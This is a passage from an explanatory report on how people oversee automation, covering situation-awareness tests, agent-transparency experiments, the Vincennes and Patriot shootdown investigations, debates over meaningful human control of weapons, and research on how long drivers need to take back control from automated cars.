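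SAGAT's biggest practical limit is that it requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real aircraft. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, looked for an alternative in brain activity. They recorded electrical signals from 29 people and blood-oxygen changes from 24 during a complex task. Even if such signals track awareness reliably, they are unlikely to show which fact an operator has missed.

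A high awareness score does not guarantee a timely override either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. If the correlation were 0.4, for example, awareness would account for only 16% of the variation in performance.

### Awareness before a failure and speed afterwards

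In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people who had let an aid do more of the work would be slower once it stopped. Participants made navigation decisions, some by themselves and others with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Depending on the group, the system recommended a choice, asked for agreement before acting, acted unless the participant objected, or did everything alone. When the system failed, participants had to decide without it.

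Decisions after the failure were slower where awareness had been lower, and how much control participants had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively watching one. According to *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an intermediate level of automation improved participants' perception of the situation but not their understanding of it. These participants would have been somewhat like the Cali crew, who had many of the facts but still needed minutes to make sense of them.

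The result makes awareness tests useful for measuring oversight, because a low score can indicate a risk of slow recovery before anything has failed. But the result doesn't prove that low awareness caused the delay. Participants whose system did everything also had less recent practice at making decisions, and that alone could have slowed them down.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested ten levels of automation with 30 students. Participants earned points for eliminating coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so participants needed a strategy. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the screen, generated options, chose one and carried it out.

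Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times for SAGAT questions. Because the freezes and failures were in separate trials, the questions couldn't affect how students recovered.

Students handled the most boxes when they planned for themselves and the computer helped carry out the plan. They handled fewer when they and the computer generated options together, which is how many decision aids work. Yet help with carrying out a plan had a cost when the automation failed. Endsley's slides from 2000 show that people recovered most slowly when they had been able to queue up tasks in advance for the computer. (Driving researchers later measured how long people need to regain awareness after taking back the wheel.)

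### Showing the aid's plan, reasons and uncertainty

Showing operators more of how an aid works might restore their understanding if automation has weakened it. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory set out what to show in their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model (2014), which follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An "agent" is a program that pursues a goal with some independence. At level 1, the display shows the agent's goal and intended actions. Level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds its predictions, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

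In 2016, Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested displays based on the model with 30 people who directed uncrewed vehicles. An agent offered two plans for each mission and recommended one. It recommended the wrong plan in three out of eight missions because it lacked information the participant had, such as the commander's intentions. Each participant used three versions of the display. The simplest showed the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also included predictions and uncertainty.

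When the display showed more, participants were better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. They also trusted the agent more, took no longer to respond and reported no extra workload. The experiment didn't record how thoroughly participants checked the plans, so it didn't measure complacency directly.

Wright and colleagues found a less straightforward pattern. In each of their two experiments, 60 people supervised a convoy of three vehicles, watched camera feeds for threats and answered messages from a commander. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 6 of which were wrong. Participants had enough information to spot the wrong ones without its help.

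One group of 20 saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. Another also saw the reason, for example a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and how many hours old the information was. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the suggested route, and RoboLeader's explanations were much longer, covering every hazard and the weight it had given to each.

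| What participants saw | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Approximate *d′* | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards on one route** | | | | |
| Suggestion only | 46% | 7% | 1.4 | 7.6 s |
| With reason | 81% | 9% | 2.2 | 7.5 s |
| With reason and age of information | 56% | 6% | 1.7 | 8.1 s |
| **Hazards on both routes** | | | | |
| Suggestion only | 83% | 32% | 1.4 | 10.9 s |
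| With reasons | 85% | 32% | 1.5 | 12.5 s |
| With reasons and age of information | 75% | 26% | 1.3 | 12.5 s |

Wright and colleagues reported the decision times and the counts used here to calculate override rates for wrong advice. The override rates for correct advice in the second experiment were calculated by subtraction. The group that saw only suggestions averaged 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, or 4.8 mistakes. One of these was a wrong acceptance, so about 3.8 were needless overrides, out of 12 correct suggestions. The *d′* values are rough because they use group averages.

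In the first experiment, participants who saw a short reason overrode 81% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 46% for those who didn't, and took no longer. Adding the age of the information removed most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think participants didn't know how to interpret a report that was, for example, four hours old, and deferred to the agent when in doubt. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. With only 20 people in each group, the size of the drop is also uncertain.

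In the second experiment, explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. With the better map, even participants who saw no explanations overrode far more of the wrong advice than the matching group in the first experiment, but they also rejected about a third of the right advice. The two groups' *d′* was almost the same, so the second group was more willing to reject suggestions but not much better at telling good ones from bad. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different people and the better map sometimes showed conflicting hazards, which may have made the task harder.

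Wright and colleagues treated accepting wrong advice as a sign of complacency, but it is better evidence of automation bias, since participants could have checked everything and still judged wrongly. They also treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, though they acknowledged that decisions can also be quick because the task has become easier. A record of which messages and map symbols participants consulted, like the verification scores from the life-support simulation, would have helped to distinguish complacency from these other explanations.

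The commander's messages included questions about the situation, which served as real-time probes of what operators knew. In the first experiment, the group that overrode wrong advice most often had the lowest score for perceiving its surroundings. The group that also saw the age of the information had the highest score, but overrode wrong advice much less often. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Wright and colleagues suspect that the group with the best perception score had neglected route decisions to watch the cameras. Scores on questions about the wider situation can therefore be a misleading measure of oversight.

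Trust ratings were no better as a guide. In the first experiment, participants who saw only the reason trusted RoboLeader least and found it the least usable, yet they made the best use of it. In Mercado's experiment, trust and accuracy rose together. A buyer who chose the display operators trusted most might pick the better display in one case and the worse in the other.

### Does more information cost time?

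Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 transparency experiments in 2022. They found that transparency had a promising effect on awareness and performance, without adding mental workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well the display integrated the extra information. However, low workload does not mean that operators will finish reading an explanation in time, because it can be easy to read but long.

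The experiments that timed decisions suggest that the effect of extra information on speed depends on what it replaces. In the 2024 vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants decided faster with the fuller display. Its graphs showed the results of sums that participants would otherwise have had to do in their heads. The same experiment tested messages about the Recommender's confidence, which had no overall effect on accuracy or speed. But when told that confidence was lower, participants slowed down and rejected more advice, whether right or wrong. Such a warning may be worth a few seconds' delay if it leads people to check the advice, but not if it only makes them more suspicious.

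RoboLeader's short reasons added no measurable time to decisions. Its long explanations added about 1.7 seconds to decisions that had taken 10.9 seconds, a difference just short of statistical significance, and didn't improve accuracy. The map already showed the hazards, so the long explanations gave participants more to read without reducing what they had to work out.

Even these times are weak evidence of whether an override would have come soon enough. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge RoboLeader's message, after which the simulation paused until they decided, so the convoy couldn't drive into danger while they were thinking. Decision times were also more spread out in the group with the longest explanations. If individual participants' averages followed a bell curve, about 9% of people who saw only suggestions would have averaged more than 15 seconds, compared with about 31%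 of those who saw reasons and the age of the information. With a real 15-second limit, some of them would have hurried and might have skipped the explanation.

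## Air-defence accidents and the demand for meaningful human control, 1988 to 2018

RoboLeader's convoy waited whenever a participant ran out of time, but an air-defence crew can't make an approaching aircraft wait. The crew may have only a minute or two to decide whether to fire at something it sees only as a symbol on a screen. Official investigators reconstructed what US crews saw and believed before they shot down harmless aircraft in 1988 and 2003. Their findings help make concrete the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons, which campaigners and philosophers made from 2013 onwards.

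### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air flight to Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. The Iranian air force also used the airport. Seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and recorded the data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare it with the crew's testimony. The timeline below comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

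| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, civilian code | Marked the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | Sent the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, civilian code | Reported a military code and labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Captain planned to fire at 20 miles; an officer suggested it was an airliner |
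| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | Captain held fire; warnings continued |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Reported that the aircraft was descending; captain decided to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | Launched two missiles, which hit at 13,500 ft |

Aegis never recorded a military code or a descent. The military code came from a separate readout of the replies that aircraft transponders send when a ship interrogates them. The operator had selected the airliner as it took off, but the interrogation range didn't follow the selected aircraft unless someone moved it by hand. The range stayed on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied. Another crew member interrogated the airliner again and got only a civilian code, but the F-14 label stayed on the large screen.

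The reported descent is harder to explain. It came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out ranges and altitudes over the ship's internal circuit. The coordinator's own console showed the aircraft climbing. Investigators thought the coordinator might have misread the console, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure an attack is coming unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation. Nobody could establish which explanation was right. Another crew member remembered seeing 7,800 feet, which was the falling aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck. Memories like this are one reason to test what operators know during a task rather than afterwards.

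Captain Will Rogers had known about the aircraft for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire, but the reports that it was descending began only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision. The large screen he was watching was set to the gunboats and couldn't show altitude. The air-warfare officer beside him had the altitude on a small readout but passed on the reports without looking at it. He later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Two glances ten seconds apart would have shown the aircraft climbing about 300 feet from roughly 12,000 feet. There was time to make that check, though not to resolve every doubt about the aircraft.

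Several other people might have stopped the engagement. When an officer called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement and carried on. On the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, two crew members identified the aircraft as a regular pilgrim flight and said they had told their tactical action officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The *Sides*'s captain also judged the aircraft harmless and turned to watch another one. The admiral who approved the engagement from Bahrain told the *Vincennes* to warn the aircraft first, but he had no live data link to check the identification.

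Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied on Aegis alone. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was still heading for the ship and not responding to its warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor.

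The *Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of people trusting a machine too much. Its tracking data was right, but the crew trusted one another's reports instead. Design still played a part. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes this accident and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 partly to flaws in how the armed forces buy systems and develop software. That reading fits Fogarty's recommendations that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screen and find a way to make the interrogation range follow the selected aircraft.

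### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile system's computer classifies what the radar detects and can fire in two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days into the main invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards an air base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The system had sent an identification query and received no reply.

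*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. The Tornado's transponder had failed, most likely because of a power fault that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

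Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which argues for a minimum pause before lethal engagements, puts the whole event at under ten seconds. The British investigators' figure of sixty seconds is more credible because they had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements. The difference affects the remedy, because a rule guaranteeing five seconds would not have helped a crew that already had sixty.

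US Central Command also investigated. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found no negligence and that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement.

Commanders then tried to add a second look. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Less than two weeks after the first accident, this arrangement contributed to another. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives the sequence, though not the seconds between its steps:

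1. Radar interference created a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The director meant only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that didn't exist and found a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

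The screen had shown a missile, and Hawley doubts the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. The director could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby, and operators could in principle have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley attributes the board's judgement to hindsight bias. In *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Ricks (2004) reported that military investigators attributed the accident to operators at two batteries. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

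### Hawley's diagnosis

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the accidents, Major General Michael Vane asked the laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Mackworth's participants had faced similar monotony, but without a sudden emergency.

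Hawley traced the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing else flies. Patriot operated in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft, where classification mistakes were much more likely. The mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement under way. The Army at first told crews not to use it. After the mode appeared to succeed against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it more than Hawley thinks was warranted. It then acted as if automation had made the job easier, cutting both training and the experience level of its crews.

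Crews learned drills by rote and had little practice with ambiguous cases. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one in practice, regardless of the manual's rules on human control. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but it didn't lengthen training much, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

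*Patriot Wars* is one expert's account of a dispute in which he had long taken a side, and two accidents can't show how often better-trained crews would have held fire. But Hawley had raised the same concerns in a 1992 working paper, before either accident, and the British findings about training agree with his. He is less clear about the solution. He admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, and he considers it unreasonable to expect people to do it reliably.

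Crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot wrongly shot at a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties, but because of this imbalance, two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, ended in the loss of a friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only the per-sortie rate would have trusted any particular alarm far too much.

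### The danger of firing too late

A crew that rejected every engagement would have saved both aircraft but let all nine missiles through. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles did any damage. Fast, largely automatic firing contributed to that success. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley points out that they often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission to fire.

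The *Vincennes*'s captain also had reason to fear delay. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the US frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy had since reminded commanders that they didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The airliner, flying at about 380 knots, was some 95 seconds from the ship when the *Vincennes* fired. How long the captain could safely have waited depended on the aircraft's weapons, which he didn't know. An F-14 would have had to come within two miles to drop bombs, which would have given him about 75 more seconds to decide. If it had been carrying Iran's Maverick missiles, with a range of up to 13 miles, it could already have fired.

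Tests of a weapon have to count the real threats that the crew stopped too late or not at all, as well as the timely overrides. Speed still matters after launch. When the US Navy shot down one of its own jets in December 2024, the responsible officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### From positive control to meaningful control

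Patriot already operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the term, and that developers considered the requirement met if "a warm body" was at the console. A 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons instead called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but did not define judgement.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In *Killer Robots*, a response to British policy on autonomous weapons, it called for such control over each individual attack. Later that year, *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* listed the requirements. The people responsible need enough information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why the system has proposed a particular target. A person has to start the attack by a positive action, and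 those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Roff and Moyes (2016), writing for the same organisation, made explicit that "meaningful" was meant to exclude control by someone who presses a fire button whenever the computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, were wary of a standard that ordinary weapons would fail, because people have always used weapons they couldn't call back, from arrows to guided missiles. They proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful. They added that, long before any attack, designers must test the weapon and armies must train its operators so that control is effective.

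Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, started from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions, and extended it to machines. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

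A system satisfies the tracking condition if it reliably holds fire whenever its users would have a good reason to, even if no one is watching it or could react in time. Giving an operator a working veto does not satisfy the condition if the operator and machine together keep missing those reasons.

### Which conditions can be measured?

None of these proposals sets a time limit in seconds or a pass mark, but several imply that a person must understand something by a given moment, which researchers can test.

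| Condition | A possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Information about why the system proposed a target (Article 36) | Explanation absorption when the decision is due |
| An informed, conscious decision (Horowitz and Scharre) | Share of necessary readings checked before firing, together with the time left |
| Tested weapon and trained operators (Horowitz and Scharre) | Timely override rate for seeded errors, and share of real threats stopped in time |
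| Tracking (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | How often the system, with its operators, holds fire when there is a good reason to |
| Tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Whether a named person can correctly predict what the system will do |

The table leaves out accountability because it is mainly a legal and moral matter, and a court can hold people responsible without measuring how quickly they responded. The second half of tracing is left out for the same reason. A questionnaire might show that a commander acknowledges responsibility, but not that the acknowledgement is sincere.

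The Patriot accidents suggest one such test, in which engineers would replay recorded flights of friendly aircraft through the classifier with the transponder replies removed. Suppose one aircraft in a hundred flies with a dead transponder, and the computer mistakes 2% of those for missiles. Crews would then face about eight false alarms in 41,000 sorties. Planners who had seen that estimate before the war might have tightened the classification criteria, or at least warned the crews.

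A tester could have checked tracing by asking operators what happens when they return a battery's launchers to ready while the battery is in automatic mode. The tactical director either didn't know the answer or didn't remember it under pressure. Asking in a classroom would have detected only ignorance, so to find out whether operators can recall the answer under pressure, a tester would have to ask during a simulated attack.

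Tracing is a weak standard for operators because it can be met by someone else in the chain who understands the system. An engineer in the United States may have known exactly what "ready" would do, but that knowledge did not protect the pilot. If the safety of an engagement depends on a veto, the person who holds the veto must understand the system while there is still time to stop the missile.

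### Control exercised in advance

Many people who work on weapons think that human control should be sought in earlier decisions rather than in a veto in the last few seconds. Designers choose what the system may classify as a target, commanders write the rules of engagement, and planners decide where the system operates and which routes friendly aircraft take. They have days or months to make these choices. Sterz and colleagues likewise treat intervention during operation as only one form of oversight, alongside adjusting a system's parameters and reversing its faulty decisions, although a missile strike cannot be reversed.

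The official findings give this view considerable support. The British investigators thought that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered many types from around the world, should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. They also blamed loose rules of engagement and flight routes planned without regard to the Patriot batteries' positions. Their reviewing commander wanted every aircrew to confirm after take-off that their transponder worked. Fogarty recommended that airliners cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where a ship's crew would be unlikely to mistake them for attackers. Measures like these don't depend on anyone being alert at the right moment, and they spare air-defence crews many decisions they would otherwise have to make within a minute.

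Control in advance works only as well as the designers foresee the conditions of use. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, where a ship has far more time than it does near a busy airport. When conditions differ from the plan, someone on the spot has to notice, which takes understanding and time.

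Putting the launchers on standby was a sensible but limited control, set in advance, that prevented any launch until a person acted. It failed when the tactical director took them off standby without realising that, in automatic mode, this amounted to deciding to fire.

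## How long drivers need to take back control, 2013 to 2026

Researchers can put 30 drivers through the same simulated emergency and time each one, but they cannot repeat the Patriot shootdowns this way with different crews. They have run more than a hundred such driving experiments, most since 2015, because carmakers want to sell cars that drive themselves only some of the time. Level 2 automation requires the driver to keep watching the road, while level 3 lets the driver read or watch a film until the car issues a take-over request, usually a tone and a symbol on the dashboard.

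Take-over time is normally the time from the car's request that the driver take back control until the driver brakes or steers. The time budget is the time from that request until the car reaches an obstacle or some other limit of the automation.

### The standard experiment

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues described an experiment that many others have since copied. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. They told the participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it issued a takeover request. The participants did a visual search task on a screen, in 30-second bouts, to keep their eyes busy.

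After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right lane. The request to take over sounded at the same moment. Half the participants had 5 seconds before they would hit the wreck, and the other half had 7. Each person faced the emergency only once, so nobody could learn from a first attempt.

The researchers recorded several times for each driver:

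- **Gaze:** when the eyes left the search task
- **Hands:** when the driver touched the steering wheel
- **Intervention:** when the driver first turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%, which excludes small unintended movements

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) report that drivers took an average of 0.5 seconds to look back at the road and 1.5 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. They first looked in a mirror at about 3 seconds. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report that drivers began to brake or steer after an average of 2.10 seconds with a 5-second time budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. Many drivers therefore probably braked or steered before checking what was behind them.

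Drivers with the 7-second budget took about 0.8 seconds longer to act than those with the 5-second budget, which left them about 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. They still drove more roughly than people who had been driving manually when they met the same wreck, with peak acceleration averaging 5.7 m/s² compared with 1.8. With the 5-second budget, the averages were 6.8 and 2.9. The manual groups had only eight and five drivers with usable data, so these comparisons are approximate.

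Few of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder, though their take-overs would count as quick and successful if judged by time alone. The middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues point out that a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision with either time budget.

### An average of 2.72 seconds

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 mean or median take-over times, one for each group or condition. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted the medians, the times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

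Much of that range comes from differences between the tasks. In the experiment with the longest average, the car counted down 60 seconds before handing over control. In one of the fastest, drivers only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds. An average across such different tasks does not estimate how long drivers in general need.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more useful, because the experimenters changed one thing and kept the rest constant:

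| Change in conditions | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |

A driver holding a phone has to put it down and move an arm to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and interpreting the alarm. Urgency mattered about as much as the device. In a statistical model that allowed for the other factors, a typical take-over took 2.15 seconds when urgency was high and 3.43 seconds when it was low. Age had no clear effect.

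The overall average looks optimistic because drivers take over one second faster when they have done it before. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded take-overs were not their first. A driver whose car asks for help for the first time after months of smooth driving has had no recent practice, which is closer to the situation in the first-failure test from the complacency research.

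The averages are also too low because they leave out participants who never responded, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why drivers are faster when they have less time

An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, picked out the most common time budgets and the average take-over time for each:

| Time budget | Average take-over time | Share of budget used |
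|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 38% |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 51% |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 45% |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 43% |

Drivers took a little under half of the time available to take back control, however long that was. One reason is that they don't always respond as fast as they can. If a collision is three seconds away, they brake. If they have longer, they may check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel, which is sensible but makes the recorded time longer.

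The other reason is that the average leaves out drivers who run out of time. Suppose ten drivers would take 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8 seconds, an average of 4. If the experimenter cuts the time budget to 5 seconds and nobody reacts any faster, the slowest three reach the obstacle without having acted. The other seven average 3 seconds, a quarter less than before.

Drivers don't always take longer to respond when they have more time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took an average of 1.75 seconds with a 4-second budget and 1.79 seconds with a 7-second budget. In another, which tested four budgets, the average rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 with 11 seconds, then fell to 3.08 with 15. Extra seconds probably make little difference once drivers have enough time to do everything they want to do.

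Takeover times vary much more when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take over at 70 mph during ordinary motorway driving. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that the median takeover time is 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure, depending on what the driver was doing.

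A take-over time measured under one time budget is therefore weak evidence of how long drivers would take under another. Drivers who act after 2 seconds in an emergency may take far longer when nothing seems wrong, and someone who took 25 seconds in light traffic might have managed in 3. To find out whether a budget is long enough, researchers have to test it and count the people who fail to respond in time. The same applies to the five-second minimum that campaigners have proposed for weapons.

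### Understanding the road takes longer

Lu and colleagues tested how quickly people can build up a picture of the traffic. They showed 34 participants animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's seat, with four or six other cars in view. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or the same speed. Like SAGAT, the method tests people from memory after the display has gone, but the researchers also varied how long people had to look.

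Participants' estimates of the number of cars improved little after about 7 seconds, and their placement of the cars improved little after about 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. People have to find the cars before they can track them, and they can judge speed only by watching the scene change. Participants who felt they had had too little time did not score significantly worse than the others, so asking drivers whether they feel ready is a poor way to check whether they are.

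These times probably exceed what a driver needs for a simple swerve. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) added a stationary car directly ahead and asked 32 participants what they would do. In some clips a car also blocked the left lane, so the correct answer was to steer right. Participants chose right 90 times and left only 4 times, which rules out luck. Yet in 31% of the correct cases, they did not then place a car close by in the left lane.

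Drivers may have used information that they could not report, or they may have forgotten it because they had to choose a manoeuvre and rate the danger before they rebuilt the scene. A car placed too far forward or back also counted as missing. Memory tests can therefore make drivers look less aware than they were when they made the decision.

Hazards that have not yet developed are harder to spot. A parked van, for example, is a latent hazard if a child could step out from behind it. In a simulator study by Vlakveld and colleagues, 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, and had to take over shortly before each of eight latent hazards. Those who had 4 seconds' notice looked at 29% of the hazards on average, compared with 47% for those who had 6 seconds.

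Like other eye-movement records, these figures give only an upper limit on understanding. They also don't show what someone driving by hand would have noticed. Samuel and colleagues found that, after automated driving, participants needed at least 8 seconds' notice to detect latent hazards as well as people who had driven by hand throughout.

By 4 seconds, most drivers in the standard experiment had their hands on the wheel and had begun to act. Their override latency did not include the full time needed to understand the road, because they were still working out the situation after they acted. Gold and colleagues suggest that drivers brake partly to give themselves time for this. Braking first works if the danger is straight ahead, but less well if another car is close behind, or if the driver has taken over in time but hasn't noticed a person about to cross.

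### Slow drivers, simulators and spare seconds

A few drivers take much longer than the rest, which is the main reason Liang and colleagues give for not designing around the average. Their review of 100 articles includes an experiment by Körber and colleagues that gave drivers 7 seconds to take back control. In dense traffic, young drivers who were talking on the phone took an average of 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds.

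If those times followed a typical right-skewed curve (a log-normal distribution), fewer than 2% of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds. But a driver who first touches the brake after 6.9 seconds would be too late to avoid the obstacle. If steering round it takes 2 seconds, the driver has to start within 5 seconds, and the probability of acting too late is about 13%.

Liang and colleagues therefore divide the budget into two parts:

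time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

The buffer is time that designers set aside for the manoeuvre and for mistakes in the prediction. In the experiments compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds. In six of the nine experiments that tested more than one budget, researchers recommended the longest one they had tested, so the 6-second figure partly reflects which budgets they chose to test.

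It is also uncertain how well simulator times carry over to real roads. Only 5 of the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. In 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the meta-analysis average. People may respond faster in a real car because they could get hurt. But the gap may have more to do with what the drivers were doing than with the simulator. Manufacturers' test drivers are supposed to be watching the road, whereas participants were busy with another task in 377 of the 520 conditions in the meta-analysis. Zhang and colleagues think simulators can still show which conditions slow people down, even if the exact times are wrong.

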